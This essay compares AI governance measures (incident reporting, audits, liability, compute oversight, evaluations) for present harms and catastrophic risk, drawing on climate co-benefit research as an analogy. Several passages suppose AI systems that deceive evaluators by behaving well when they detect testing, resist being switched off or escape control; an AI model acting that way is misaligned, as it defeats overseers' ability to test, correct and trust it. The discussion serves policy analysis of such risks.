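# Which AI governance measures reduce both present harms and catastrophic risk

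## Present harms, catastrophic risk and the case for shared measures

AI governance is the set of laws, standards and institutions that governments and companies use to try to limit the damage that artificial intelligence does. People who work on it have long disagreed about which harms to address first. Some study the harms that AI systems cause today, such as discrimination by automated decisions. Others worry mainly that far more capable systems will cause a disaster, possibly human extinction. Legislators have little time and regulators have small budgets, so the disagreement affects which rules they write. Several writers have proposed avoiding the disagreement by starting with rules that would help with both.

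### Two kinds of risk

Present harm is damage that AI systems already do to identifiable people. *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence* (Baum, 2018) cites an example from the researcher Kate Crawford, in which racial bias in software that evaluates criminals in the United States leads to harsher sentences for African-Americans. Another example is the sexual deepfake, which is pornography of a real person made with an image generator.

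Catastrophic risk is the chance that AI contributes to mass death, to damage on the scale of a national disaster, or to a lasting loss of human control. Terrorists might use AI to design a pathogen or a chemical weapon. In 2022, Urbina and colleagues investigated whether machine-learning tools could help produce compounds resembling the nerve agent VX, and *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) treats their work as a warning. A system far more capable than people might also pursue a badly specified goal and stop anyone from switching it off. Much of the literature uses the narrower term "existential risk" for outcomes that kill everyone or permanently ruin humanity's prospects.

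Present harms and catastrophic risks are better distinguished by severity (how many people suffer and whether they can recover) and mechanism (how the damage spreads) than by date. A voice-cloning fraud in 2035 will still belong with the present harms, and a catastrophic AI-assisted attack on a country's water supply could come next month. Cyberattacks can belong to either category. Kasirzadeh lists them among the ordinary social risks of AI, but in a scenario later in the same paper, an attack on power grids across three continents sets off a global collapse. A criminal who breaks into one household's smart devices to steal an identity may use much the same skills as someone who attacks a power grid, but when the grid fails, hospitals, markets and telephone networks fail after it.

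*What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) argues for dropping the distinction between present harms and catastrophic risk. Its definition of AI safety includes any research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems, whether the harm is a breach of privacy or a war, and it argues that researchers should judge each effort on its merits. This is a good argument about who belongs in the field, but anyone comparing laws still needs the distinction, because a rule can reduce one kind of harm and do nothing about the other.

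Supporters of five measures often claim that they reduce both present harms and catastrophic risk. Incident reporting requires companies to tell a public authority when an AI system has caused or nearly caused harm. In an audit, someone independent of a company checks its systems or practices against a stated standard. Liability makes those who build or deploy an AI system pay for the damage it does. Compute oversight tracks or restricts the computing power that developers need to train and run the largest models. Evaluation mandates require developers to test what a model can do or tends to do.

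### The charge of distraction

Many critics object that talk of catastrophe crowds out other concerns. In a 2016 article that Baum quotes, Crawford called warnings about superintelligent machines "a distraction from the very real problems with artificial intelligence today". The argument resumed in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from the AI company Anthropic and wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Coxon's colleague Evan Hubinger put the chance at more than 10 per cent within ten years, according to Ball's *We're all going to die, but not from AI*. Within days, Bender, Hanna and Muldowney (2026) complained in *What To Read To Stay Grounded Amidst AI Doomerism* that policymakers who should know better were falling for a Big Tech narrative. In a local television report that November, KIRO 7's *UW researcher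 warns AI hype masks real damage* (2026), Bender asked regulators to attend to "the real harms", including those to workers, the environment, education and health care.

Some critics also argue that warnings of extinction benefit AI companies. The AI researcher Timnit Gebru told Goodman (2026), in *The Real Existential Risk Is AI Company CEOs*, that the companies' extinction talk was "a ploy for regulatory capture", meaning an attempt to control their regulators rather than answer for harm under existing law. Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, accepts that AI carries many real risks but argues that a decade of such warnings has made the leading companies richer, because investors respond to each one by putting in billions more.

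*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) finds that these arguments appear mostly in blogs, opinion pages and social media, and that hardly any scholarly work develops them systematically. One of the fuller statements comes from the advocacy group AlgorithmWatch, in Müller and Spielkamp's *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*. They object to the arithmetic of longtermism, the view that effects on the far future should dominate decisions. Suppose a policy lowers the chance of extinction by one in a million, and extinction would prevent a trillion future lives. Multiplying the two credits the policy with saving a million lives, and almost nothing done for people today can compete. Yet the probabilities, they argue, are the personal judgements of polled experts, not measured frequencies like those of a coin toss. Müller and Spielkamp conclude that work on present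 and long-term risk could in theory inform each other, but that in practice such a framework will always put long-term risk first.

That criticism applies to people who base their argument on future generations, but not to Hubinger. Someone who believes that everyone now alive has a one-in-ten chance of dying within a decade can rank that risk first without counting future people.

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether talk of existential risk draws attention away from present harms. They ran three preregistered online survey experiments between February and June 2024, with 10,800 participants in total. The first had 3,000 participants in the United States, the second had 3,000 split evenly between the United States and the United Kingdom, and the third had 4,800 in the United States. A control group read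 no headlines. Everyone else read five headlines with their opening lines, all on a single theme, which was either AI as an existential threat, AI's immediate harms, or AI's benefits. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the themes would differ in content but not in tone. Across the three studies, participants rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how significant they would be.

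The existential headlines raised fear of catastrophe. Ratings of AI's capability to cause one rose by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and by 0.25 in the third. Concern about immediate harms did not fall consistently, and in the first study ratings of AI's capability to cause them rose by 0.18 points. One result that favours the critics came from the second study, where people who had read the existential headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. After statistical adjustment, that drop narrowly missed the usual threshold of significance (p = 0.051, against 0.05). The third and largest study found no such drop, and its participants rated immediate harms more likely than existential ones whichever headlines they had seen.

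So the paper's title is slightly stronger than its data justify. Hoes was more careful in University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, saying that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones. Five headlines are also very little exposure compared with years of news coverage. The larger difficulty is that survey respondents can worry about one risk without worrying less about another, but a legislative committee that spends its autumn hearings on superintelligence cannot use them for hiring software, and a foundation cannot give the same dollar twice. The public's ratings don't show whether work on long-term risks takes time or money away from present harms.

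Legislators have noticed the warnings. After Coxon's resignation, *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) quoted one House Democrat who wanted Congress to "act with urgency". *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reported that dozens of members of both parties were promoting new proposals to regulate AI models, after years of limited action. This burst of activity could displace bills on present harms or help them advance.

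Müller and Spielkamp write that the funder Open Philanthropy directed $336 million to AI safety research and, through a fellowship, placed an adviser with Senator Martin Heinrich, who later helped lead the Senate's work on AI policy. This is evidence of influence, but it doesn't show whether the money would otherwise have gone to present harms. Published AI safety research covers more than extinction. *From Doomsday to Due Diligence* (Kasirzadeh, 2025) describes a review by Kasirzadeh and Balint Gyevnar of 383 peer-reviewed papers on AI safety published up to November 2023. Only a very small fraction dealt explicitly with extinction, and about two-thirds proposed or tested concrete ways to reduce a risk.

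### Whether present fixes will hold

People who fear catastrophe also have doubts about shared measures. Some regard present harms as smaller. Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google in 2023 to speak about the dangers of AI, said that Gebru's concerns were not "existentially serious". A deeper objection is that rules designed for today's systems will stop working when the systems become much more capable.

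In *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, Kokotajlo (2026) told a US Senate subcommittee that the leading companies plan to reach superintelligence by automating AI research. Kokotajlo, who used to forecast AI progress at OpenAI and now leads the AI Futures Project, a research nonprofit, guessed that there was about a 50 per cent chance they would automate this research by the end of 2028. Humans would then resemble the board of directors of a company staffed entirely by AIs, and would rely on AI-written explanations to know what was going on. An outside auditor or regulator would presumably depend on the same explanations.

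Developers and governments concede part of this. Hubinger, whose post Marcus reproduces, wrote that Anthropic does "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". Alignment means making a system pursue the goals its developers intend. The UK government's Alignment Project, which Müller and Spielkamp quote, is based on the premise that current methods of training and control are "likely insufficient for the systems of tomorrow". Most safety tests also rely on observing what a model does, and Harding and Kirk-Giannini note that many researchers expect behaviour to be weak evidence once a model can deceive. A test that reliably finds racial bias in a hiring tool may reveal little about a model that behaves well because it detects that it is being tested.

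Kasirzadeh replies that safety engineering has always advanced incrementally. Early aircraft inspections grew into today's airworthiness rules over decades of learning from failures. She grants that AI poses fundamentally different challenges but argues that its standards could develop the same way. The comparison supports starting now, since training inspectors and building institutions takes years. It does not resolve Kokotajlo's objection, because the aviation industry and its regulators survived each crash and could learn from it, whereas a permanent loss of control would not leave AI developers and regulators able to do the same. Of the five measures, his objection applies most strongly to audits and evaluations, which require people to understand a model, and less to compute oversight, which can work by counting chips.

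### Present harms that accumulate

In her 2024 paper, Kasirzadeh questions whether present harms and catastrophic risk are separate. She observes that writers on existential risk usually picture a decisive event in which one superintelligent system escapes control and overwhelms everything connected to it. Under her accumulative hypothesis, many smaller disruptions build up and weaken society's ability to recover, until some trigger causes an irreversible collapse. She compares this to climate change, where each emission seems minor.

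She illustrates this with a scenario set in 2040. Deepfakes and personalised propaganda have worn away agreement about facts. Insecure household devices have given criminals large networks of hijacked machines, surveillance has eroded trust in government, and automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025. An attack on the power grids then causes blackouts, which crash markets that automated trading had already made unstable. People who no longer believe official sources riot. Governments busy at home cannot coordinate a response, and regional conflicts grow into wars.

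Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022) had made a similar argument in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*. They use "risk factor" to mean something that raises the probability of an existential catastrophe without being one itself. For example, a war between great powers would be a risk factor if it pushed them towards weapons of mass destruction. Even Müller and Spielkamp describe a possible chain of this kind, in which human rights violations lead to the decay of democracy, which in turn leads to a failure to coordinate against existential threats.

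If the hypothesis is right, a law against deepfakes might lower catastrophic risk even if nobody designed it to. Kasirzadeh notes, however, that not all social risks have existential implications, and she leaves open where the critical thresholds lie. She supports the hypothesis with systems theory and a thought experiment, and calls for simulations and monitoring to test it. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that feedback in her scenario only makes things worse, whereas real societies notice what is happening to them and organise against it. He also thinks the anticipation of advanced AI could itself set off abrupt social conflict. If he is right, an unopposed slide into catastrophe is less likely, but harms too gradual to provoke opposition could still build up.

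The position paper *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) argues that attention to vivid catastrophes and identifiable incidents can miss such harms from everyday use. It treats the mechanisms as open questions and does not assume that repeated use of AI is harmful. If the paper is right, a law that requires reporting only after a discrete incident would also miss these harms.

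The accumulative view does not imply that one kind of oversight is enough for every risk. Kasirzadeh recommends central control and international monitoring for decisive catastrophes, modelled on nuclear non-proliferation. For accumulating harms, she recommends many sector regulators who share data, much as financial regulators monitor systemic risk. She would combine the two approaches in a tiered system.

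### Measures meant to serve both

Baum calls the two camps presentists and futurists, and points out that both want AI to be good for society, unlike researchers who build it for intellectual interest alone. He sees three ways they can work together without compromise. AI researchers could make concern for social effects a norm of their profession, and the norm might last as the technology advances. They could also work on technical problems that arise at every level of capability, such as the unintended harmful behaviour that Dario Amodei and colleagues catalogued in 2016. Governments could use near-term AI policy to build expertise and institutions, and write rules broad enough to still apply as the technology changes, though Baum proposes few specific ones. He advises leading with near-term issues because policymakers care about them more. In earlier work he had suggested winning support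 for action on long-term risks through near-term co-benefits, which are gains for one goal from a measure adopted for another.

*Existing Policy Proposals Targeting Present and Future Harms*, a one-page document from the Center for AI Safety, contains more specific proposals. It endorsed three measures that others had put forward for present harms: legal liability and regulatory scrutiny of the whole product cycle, both from the AI Now Institute, and human oversight of automated decisions, from the European Union's AI Act, then still a proposal. The Center, which also published the 2023 statement ranking extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, argued that each measure would address both present harms and catastrophic risk. Liability, for example, would redress harm from misinformation and biased algorithms and push companies to take safety seriously from the start.

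The other two pairings are less straightforward. Scrutiny of training data would help reduce bias, but the Center says it would also slow the development of more capable AI, which many people would consider a drawback. A person with the power to override a system can catch a biased decision and might also disable a dangerous machine, but only while that person still understands what the machine is doing. Kokotajlo expects people to lose that understanding.

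Arnold and Toner (2024), of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, propose a longer list of measures in *AI Regulation's Champions Can Seize Common Ground—or Be Swept Aside*. They want governments to hire and pay for more AI expertise, and to invest in the science of measuring AI systems, because they consider current metrics unstandardised and easy to manipulate. They also want independent audits, perhaps as a condition of selling some systems to federal agencies, and a public body to supervise the auditors, as one already does for auditors of company accounts. They propose a public incident-tracking system with government funding and investigatory powers, and say developers of high-stakes AI should have to disclose training data, internal test results and risk-management practices. Finally, they want clear liability rules, since companies that can't be held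 accountable have little reason to make their products safe.

| Measure | Arnold and Toner | Center for AI Safety |
|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting | Yes, as a public tracking system | No |
| Audits | Yes, by independent auditors under public supervision | Only as general regulatory scrutiny |
| Liability | Yes | Yes |
| Compute oversight | No | No |
| Evaluation mandates | In part: better measurement, and disclosure of internal tests | No |

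Public expertise and general disclosure, the remaining items on Arnold and Toner's list, support the other measures more than they compete with them. For example, an incident report is of little use to an agency without staff who can interpret it. The absence of compute oversight from both lists matters more. A rule that applies above a certain amount of training compute covers the largest models, but a résumé screener or a deepfake tool may need comparatively little, so compute oversight has a less obvious benefit for present harms than the other four measures.

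Arnold and Toner also had a political aim. They looked for policies that each camp could support for its own reasons, so that the two might stop fighting and unite against industry lobbying. But their agreement would not guarantee that a policy survives in a legislature or reduces harm. Both camps could welcome an audit law that changes nothing in practice, or one that protects job applicants while drawing scarce inspectors away from the most capable models. The question for each of the five measures is therefore whether it reduces both present harm and catastrophic risk, only one of them, or one at the other's expense.

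## How climate research measures air-quality benefits

Climate researchers have studied a similar question since the 1990s. Governments limit carbon dioxide to slow global warming, and the same limits often make the air healthier. Researchers estimate how many deaths a carbon policy would prevent through cleaner air, assign a monetary value to preventing them, and compare that value with the policy's cost. Early papers called such gains "ancillary benefits", and later ones call them "co-benefits".

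### Why one source causes both problems

Burning coal, oil or gas releases carbon dioxide, which warms the planet, along with sulphur dioxide, nitrogen oxides and fine particles, which damage people's hearts and lungs. Gallagher and Holloway (2020), in *Integrating Air Quality and Public Health Benefits in U.S. Decarbonization Strategies*, attribute 4.2 million deaths a year to air pollution. The pollutant most closely linked to early death is PM2.5, particles less than 2.5 micrometres across. Some of these particles come straight from the fire, and others form in the air from sulphur dioxide and nitrogen oxides. Nitrogen oxides also help form ground-level ozone, which harms people and crops.

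A power company that burns less coal cuts several pollutants at once, whether or not it means to. How much health improves depends on where the emissions are cut. A tonne of carbon dioxide has the same effect on the climate wherever it comes from, but the pollutants emitted with it do their damage near the source and downwind, and do more where many people live. Coal also produces more of these pollutants than natural gas does for the same amount of electricity. Gallagher and Holloway report that renewable energy brings the largest health gains in the Upper Midwest and Mid-Atlantic, the most coal-dependent parts of the United States, and the smallest in California, which had a single coal plant. In *Clearing the Air*, Boyce and Pastor (2013) measure the difference by dividing the harm from the accompanying pollutants by the carbon dioxide emitted. They argue that an efficient policy would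 make deeper cuts where this ratio is high.

Slower warming also improves the air directly, because heat helps ozone and particles form. Chang, Hess and colleagues (2017), in *Ancillary health effects of climate mitigation scenarios as drivers of policy uptake*, reviewed 42 studies and concluded that this effect will stay smaller than that of cutting emissions from shared sources until at least mid-century. When those emissions are cut, the air improves as soon as the burning stops, while the climate takes decades or centuries to respond.

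### From a policy to a death avoided

Almost all of these estimates come from a chain of models, each using the output of the one before. The first model estimates how companies and households would respond to a policy. *A systems approach to evaluating the air quality co-benefits* (Thompson, Rausch and colleagues, 2014) used a model of the whole US economy, in which a carbon limit raises some prices and shifts output between industries and regions. *US power plant carbon standards and clean air and health co-benefits* (Driscoll, Buonocore and colleagues, 2015) used a model of the power industry that estimates emissions from each of 2,417 fossil-fuel plants.

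Either way, the modeller has to compare the result with a baseline, a forecast of emissions without the policy. The choice matters because a carbon policy should not be credited with pollution cuts that other rules would have made anyway. US emissions of sulphur dioxide, nitrogen oxides and carbon monoxide fell by 20 to 30 per cent between 2005 and 2012. When Thompson and colleagues replaced the 2005 figures in their calculation with 2012 figures, the estimated health benefits of the same carbon policies shrank by 16 to 24 per cent.

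The next model turns emissions into concentrations, the amount of pollution in the air at each place. Wind spreads the pollutants, rain washes some of them out, and chemical reactions turn one into another. A full atmospheric model divides the map into squares and solves equations for the movement and chemistry of the air in each one. The squares were 12 kilometres wide in the power-plant study and 36 kilometres wide in the economy-wide one. Simpler "reduced-form" models replace these equations with fixed relationships taken from earlier runs of a full model, such as how much a tonne of sulphur dioxide from one county adds to particle levels in another.

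Simplified models need far less computing, so researchers can compare many policies and regions, or run several models and see whether they agree. Full models are better at representing chemistry in which pollution does not change in proportion to emissions, and at predicting the most polluted days, on which US air-quality law partly depends. But a full model with grid squares 36 kilometres wide averages out the higher pollution beside a busy road.

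Air quality can improve by a much smaller percentage than emissions fall. In a modelling study of energy efficiency that Gallagher and Holloway describe, a 12 per cent cut in summer electricity demand lowered power-plant emissions of nitrogen oxides by 13.2 per cent and of sulphur dioxide by 12.6 per cent. But PM2.5 in the air people breathe fell by only 0.55 per cent, and ozone by 0.45 per cent. Assuming that the air would improve in proportion to emissions would have overstated the gain more than twentyfold.

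Researchers estimate how many deaths cleaner air would prevent using a concentration–response function, a formula for how much the risk of death or illness rises with each extra unit of pollution. The formula is based on studies that follow large populations, and researchers apply it to the number of people in each place, their ages and their existing death rates. Chang and colleagues found that some researchers treat the relationship as a straight line and others as a curve. Some assume that pollution below a certain level does no harm, and they have set that level anywhere from 7.5 to 50 micrograms of PM2.5 per cubic metre, although there is evidence of harm below that range. Most of the underlying health studies come from rich countries, so the formulas may not hold in cities with much dirtier air. For the best policy that Driscoll and colleagues examined, the central estimate was 3,500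 deaths avoided a year. *Maps of preventable premature deaths show stakes are high* (Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, 2015) gives a range of 780 to 6,100, which reflects uncertainty about the health formulas alone.

Finally, economists convert deaths into money with the value of a statistical life, an estimate of what people will pay for small reductions in their risk of dying. If each of a million people would pay $7.40 to lower their own risk by one in a million, together they would pay $7.4 million to prevent one expected death. The US Environmental Protection Agency uses $7.4 million as its central figure, in 2006 dollars. The way economists value deaths affects nearly the whole result. In Buonocore, Lambert and colleagues' *An Analysis of Costs and Health Co-Benefits* (2016), avoided deaths made up 99.8 per cent of the value of a power-plant rule's health gains. Saari and colleagues,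 in *A self-consistent method to assess air quality co-benefits*, instead valued cleaner air through its effects on the whole economy and arrived at only about $6 per tonne of carbon dioxide.

A single total is not very reliable when several steps have errors this large. Comparisons between policies are more reliable. Thompson and colleagues point out that a wrong health formula or value of life raises or lowers the benefits of every policy in a study together, so it doesn't change which policy ranks highest.

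### Screening 400 pollution controls

Most researchers start from one climate policy and estimate its health effects. *Simultaneously Mitigating Near-Term Climate Change and Improving Human Health and Food Security* (Shindell, Kuylenstierna et al., 2012) started from about 400 existing pollution controls and searched for those that would also slow warming. It focused on methane and black carbon (soot). Methane is a strong greenhouse gas that also helps to form ozone, and soot absorbs sunlight and harms lungs.

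A single control usually changes several pollutants, and some of them cool the planet. A smoky stove emits soot, which warms, along with organic particles, which reflect sunlight and cool. The researchers therefore counted every pollutant that each control would affect if all countries adopted it fully by 2030. They multiplied each change in emissions by the pollutant's global warming potential, a measure of how much warming a tonne of it causes compared with a tonne of carbon dioxide, and added up the results:

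net climate effect = sum over all pollutants of (tonnes avoided × warming potential per tonne)

Pollutants that cool the climate have a negative warming potential. Suppose a cleaner stove prevents soot equivalent to 100 tonnes of carbon dioxide and organic particles whose cooling would have offset 30 tonnes. The stove's score is 100 minus 30, or 70. A control that removes mainly sulphur dioxide, which cools the climate, can have a negative score even though it saves lives.

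The researchers ranked the controls by this score. The top 14 accounted for nearly 90 per cent of the whole list's potential climate benefit. Seven reduce methane from coal mines, oil and gas production, long-distance gas pipelines, landfills, wastewater, manure and rice paddies. The other seven reduce soot. Four of those are technical measures for diesel vehicles, cooking stoves, brick kilns and coke ovens. Three depend mainly on regulation: a ban on burning farm waste, the removal of the dirtiest vehicles, and a switch to modern fuels for cooking and heating.

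Health played almost no part in the ranking. The researchers assumed that every control improves air quality, and they acknowledge that a list chosen for health would have been quite different. They used two atmospheric models to calculate deaths and crop losses, but only after selecting the controls. Together the 14 controls would avoid about 0.5°C of warming by 2050, 0.7 to 4.7 million early deaths a year, and 30 to 135 million tonnes of crop losses a year. Central estimates differ widely among the three groups of controls.

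| Group of controls | Warming avoided by 2050 | Early deaths avoided per year | Crop losses avoided per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Methane | 0.28°C | 47,000 | 27 million tonnes |
| Soot, technical | 0.12°C | 1,720,000 | 24 million tonnes |
| Soot, regulatory | 0.07°C | 619,000 | 2 million tonnes |

The methane controls provide more than half of the avoided warming but only about 2 per cent of the avoided deaths. Almost all the health gain comes from the soot controls, whose effect on the climate is much less certain. The estimated range for the regulatory group of soot controls includes a slight warming. The package therefore serves both goals well, but a government that adopted only the methane controls or only the soot controls could get most of one benefit and little of the other.

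Shindell and colleagues valued the benefits of methane controls at $700 to $5,000 per tonne of methane, and about two-thirds of the reductions would cost less than $250 per tonne. Methane and soot leave the air quickly, so cutting them early slows warming over the next few decades but has little effect on long-term temperatures. Peak warming depends mainly on carbon dioxide, which these controls barely reduce.

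### What a tonne is worth

To compare results across policies, researchers often divide the value of the health gains by the tonnes of carbon dioxide avoided. Nemet, Holloway and Meier surveyed earlier work in *Implications of incorporating air quality co-benefits into climate change policymaking* (2010) and found values from $2 to $196 per tonne, with a mean of $49. The survey covered 48 estimates, according to *Air-quality improvements offset climate policy costs* (Sakai, 2010), a report from the researchers' university. The later review by Chang and colleagues found a range of $2 to $380.

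Some of this spread comes from real differences between places, and some from what the researchers chose to count. *Co-benefits for human health*, from the IPCC, the United Nations body that assesses climate science, notes that the low estimates come from studies of only one pollutant. Sources also disagree about where the benefits are highest. The New Republic's *Study* reports that benefits in the Nemet survey averaged $44 per ton in wealthy countries and $81 in developing ones. An analysis of 15 large emitters by the London School of Economics (LSE) mostly found benefits of $50 to $100 per tonne, generally larger in rich countries. It attributed the highest figures, for Japan, Germany and the UK, to how much those economies produce for each tonne they emit.

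The table shows the net result per tonne for a measure that costs $30 for each tonne of carbon dioxide it avoids, roughly the upper limit for the policies under discussion in 2010. Whether the measure is worth adopting depends on its air-quality benefit and on the value of the climate damage it prevents. For the climate value, Shindell and colleagues mention $21 per tonne as one option, and the US government later estimated $43 for carbon dioxide emitted in 2020. The results don't account for small differences in the year of the dollars.

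| Air-quality benefit | Climate benefit not counted | Climate benefit $21 | Climate benefit $43 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not counted | −$30 | −$9 | +$13 |
| Low ($2) | −$28 | −$7 | +$15 |
| Middle ($49) | +$19 | +$40 | +$62 |
| High ($196) | +$166 | +$187 | +$209 |

At a climate value of $43, the measure passes on its climate benefit alone, so the co-benefit from cleaner air adds to its value but does not change the decision. At $21, the measure falls $9 short. The middle and high estimates of the co-benefit close that gap, but the low estimate does not. The co-benefit changes the decision only when the climate benefit alone is less than the cost and the two benefits together are more.

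If the same measure cost $100 per tonne, the middle air-quality estimate of $49 would not be enough to justify it, since adding even the higher climate value of $43 gives only $92. The benefits would exceed the cost only under the high air-quality estimate, which may come from a crowded, polluted region very different from the one where the government plans to act.

### Benefits as a share of cost

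Thompson and colleagues compared three US policies that would each cut carbon dioxide emissions by 500 million tonnes in 2030, equal to a tenth of 2006 emissions. The policies were a clean energy standard for electricity, a transport policy for cars and trucks, and a cap-and-trade system that set one limit for the whole economy and let companies trade permits. The health benefits were worth between 26 and 1,050 per cent of a policy's cost, depending on the policy and the economic assumptions.

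Most of that range comes from the costs. Under standard assumptions, the health benefits were $139 billion for cap-and-trade, $247 billion for the clean energy standard and $287 billion for the transport policy, so the highest was about twice the lowest. The costs were $14 billion, $208 billion and $1,028 billion respectively. Cap-and-trade had by far the highest ratio of health benefits to costs, despite having the smallest benefits, because companies could cut emissions wherever it was cheapest. A high ratio can therefore reflect a policy's low cost rather than a large number of lives saved.

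The ratio of health benefits to cost also falls as a policy becomes stricter. When the researchers roughly doubled the emissions cut under cap-and-trade, the benefits rose to $400 billion, but the cost rose almost ninefold to $124 billion because companies had already used up the cheapest options. The benefits therefore fell from nearly 1,000 per cent of the cost to about 320 per cent. The researchers expected cleaner air to offset a much smaller share of the cost for cuts of 80 per cent or more, which they considered necessary to keep warming below 2°C. They saw air quality as a good reason to start cutting emissions, but not as enough to justify the whole programme.

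More recent work on very deep emissions cuts is more encouraging. *The public health co-benefits of strategies consistent with net-zero emissions* (Moutet, Bernard and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 58 studies covering 125 scenarios in which emissions fall to net zero or warming stays within the limits of the Paris Agreement. Nearly all the studies looked at air quality, and a few added healthier diets or more walking and cycling. Health improved in 94 of the 96 scenarios that could be put on a common scale, and the median scenario prevented 1.5 per cent of all deaths. Thirteen studies compared the value of the health gains with the cost of the policies, and in 11 the gains were larger.

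These results are more compatible with the finding about strict policies than they seem. The largest benefits were in China and India, where pollution is heavy and population dense, whereas Thompson and colleagues studied the United States. Only 13 of the 58 studies compared the benefits with costs. The estimates are also projections that were not checked against deaths after a real policy took effect, and the reviewers rated the studies lower on their handling of uncertainty and harmful side effects. Only six studies examined how the gains would be distributed among disadvantaged groups.

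Moutet and colleagues also found a political advantage. A country that cuts its emissions gets little protection from climate change unless other countries do the same, so each is tempted to wait. Cleaner air depends less on such cooperation. Of 35 national or local studies of air pollution, 34 found substantial local benefits regardless of what neighbouring countries did.

### Same aim, different design

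Before the Environmental Protection Agency completed its Clean Power Plan in 2015, Driscoll and colleagues compared three possible rules for carbon dioxide from US power plants. One required only that coal plants burn their fuel more efficiently. Another set moderately strict targets for each state but let power companies meet them in many ways, including cleaner fuels, renewable energy, trading between states and programmes to reduce electricity demand. The third imitated a national carbon tax of $43 per tonne. All changes below are relative to a 2020 baseline that included existing air-quality rules.

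| Rule | Carbon dioxide | Sulphur dioxide | Nitrogen oxides | Deaths avoided per year | Deaths avoided per million tonnes of carbon dioxide cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency at coal plants | −2.2% | +3% | −3% | −10 | −0.2 |
| Flexible state targets | −23.6% | −27% | −22% | 3,500 | 7.3 |
| Carbon tax | −39.8% | −27% | −16% | 3,200 | 4.0 |

The efficiency rule would have caused about ten extra deaths a year. A more efficient coal plant is cheaper to run, so its owner runs it for longer, and at several dirty plants the extra hours would have added more pollution than the efficiency gain removed. Researchers call this an emissions rebound.

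The carbon tax produced by far the largest cut in carbon dioxide, yet it prevented slightly fewer deaths than the flexible targets (3,200 compared with 3,500). Under the tax, power companies still relied heavily on fossil fuels, including a growing share of coal power with equipment that captures carbon dioxide, and the tax paid for no new programmes to reduce demand. The flexible targets made heavy use of such programmes, which avoid all the pollution from generating the electricity they save. The difference in deaths is small, and the researchers concede that so much carbon capture by 2020 may seem implausible. The efficiency rule's failure is harder to dismiss, because it follows from an ordinary incentive to run cheaper plants more.

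Buonocore and colleagues then estimated costs for the flexible targets. The health gains in 2020 were worth $29 billion, or about $55 per short ton of carbon dioxide, close to the average in the 2010 survey. The central cost estimate was $17 billion, which leaves a net gain of $12 billion. The size of that gain depended on how they accounted for spending on energy efficiency, which costs money at once and saves it for years. If they spread all of this spending over time, the policy paid for itself even without the health gains. If they charged all of it to 2020, the cost rose to $39 billion, for a net loss of $10 billion.

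Costs and health gains also differed widely between regions, which the national total did not show. Under the central cost estimate, Ohio, Pennsylvania and West Virginia would pay $310 million in 2020 for health gains worth $5.4 billion, while the Pacific Northwest would pay $980 million for gains worth $57 million.

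## How trade-offs are found, and how to test AI measures for them

*One Atmosphere* (Zusman, Unger and colleagues, 2021) traces the earliest research on co-benefits partly to a wish to convince rich countries that cutting greenhouse gases would also clean the air at home. Only since about 2015 have some researchers preferred the word "co-impacts", which also covers losses, such as the jobs that disappear when a coal plant closes. By then, researchers had already found several conflicts between climate and clean-air goals, using different methods, some of which would also work for AI rules.

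### Four conflicts between climate and clean air

A diesel car burns less fuel per kilometre than a similar petrol car and so emits less carbon dioxide, which is why many governments encouraged diesel. Britain began to base its annual car tax on carbon dioxide emissions in 2001, and diesel's share of new cars rose from about one in seven in 2000 to about half in 2012. But diesel cars at the time emitted considerably more nitrogen oxides and particles than petrol cars. Mazzi and Dowlatabadi (2007), in *Air Quality Impacts of Climate Mitigation*, estimated that the extra particles from Britain's switch would kill between 20 and 300 people a year.

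Official tests understated diesel cars' nitrogen oxide emissions. Regulators tested cars on rollers in a laboratory, using a fixed sequence of speeds that every manufacturer knew. In 2013 researchers at West Virginia University put portable instruments in three diesel cars and drove them on American roads. The two Volkswagens emitted between 5 and 35 times the legal limit. In 2015 Volkswagen admitted that about 11 million of its cars worldwide had software that detected the laboratory test and ran the emission controls properly only during the test. A modeller who trusted the laboratory figures would have underestimated the harm, even if the rest of the model was good.

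Cutting sulphur pollution presents the reverse problem, because it is good for health and bad for the climate. Sulphur dioxide from ships and coal plants forms harmful particles that also cool the planet by reflecting sunlight and brightening clouds. In January 2020 the International Maritime Organization, the UN body that regulates shipping, lowered the limit on sulphur in most ship fuel from 3.5 to 0.5 per cent. Before the change, *Cleaner fuels for ships provide public health benefits with climate tradeoffs* (Sofiev et al., 2018) used atmospheric models to compare the year 2020 with and without the new fuel. In the models, the new fuel cut deaths from ship pollution by about a third, to roughly 250,000 a year. It also cut the cooling from ship pollution by about 80 per cent, which added around 3 per cent to the total warming influence of human activity.

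Few people would keep using the dirty fuel for its cooling effect. Sulphate particles fall out of the air within days or weeks while carbon dioxide accumulates, so ships would have to keep emitting pollution that kills people just to hold off the same amount of warming. A government that cuts sulphur pollution therefore also needs to cut greenhouse gases faster.

The trouble with electric cars comes from chemistry. Fresh exhaust contains nitric oxide, which reacts with ozone and destroys it:

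NO + O₃ → NO₂ + O₂

Further downwind, sunlight breaks up the nitrogen dioxide and ozone forms again. A busy city centre can therefore have less ozone than its suburbs. If electric cars replace petrol cars, there is less nitric oxide to destroy ozone in the centre, and ozone there can rise. Gallagher and Holloway found that electric cars generally improve the air on the most polluted days but can raise ozone in urban centres. A simple formula that assumes the same health gain from every tonne of nitrogen oxides avoided would miss this increase. Eight of the nine transport studies in their review used full atmospheric models instead.

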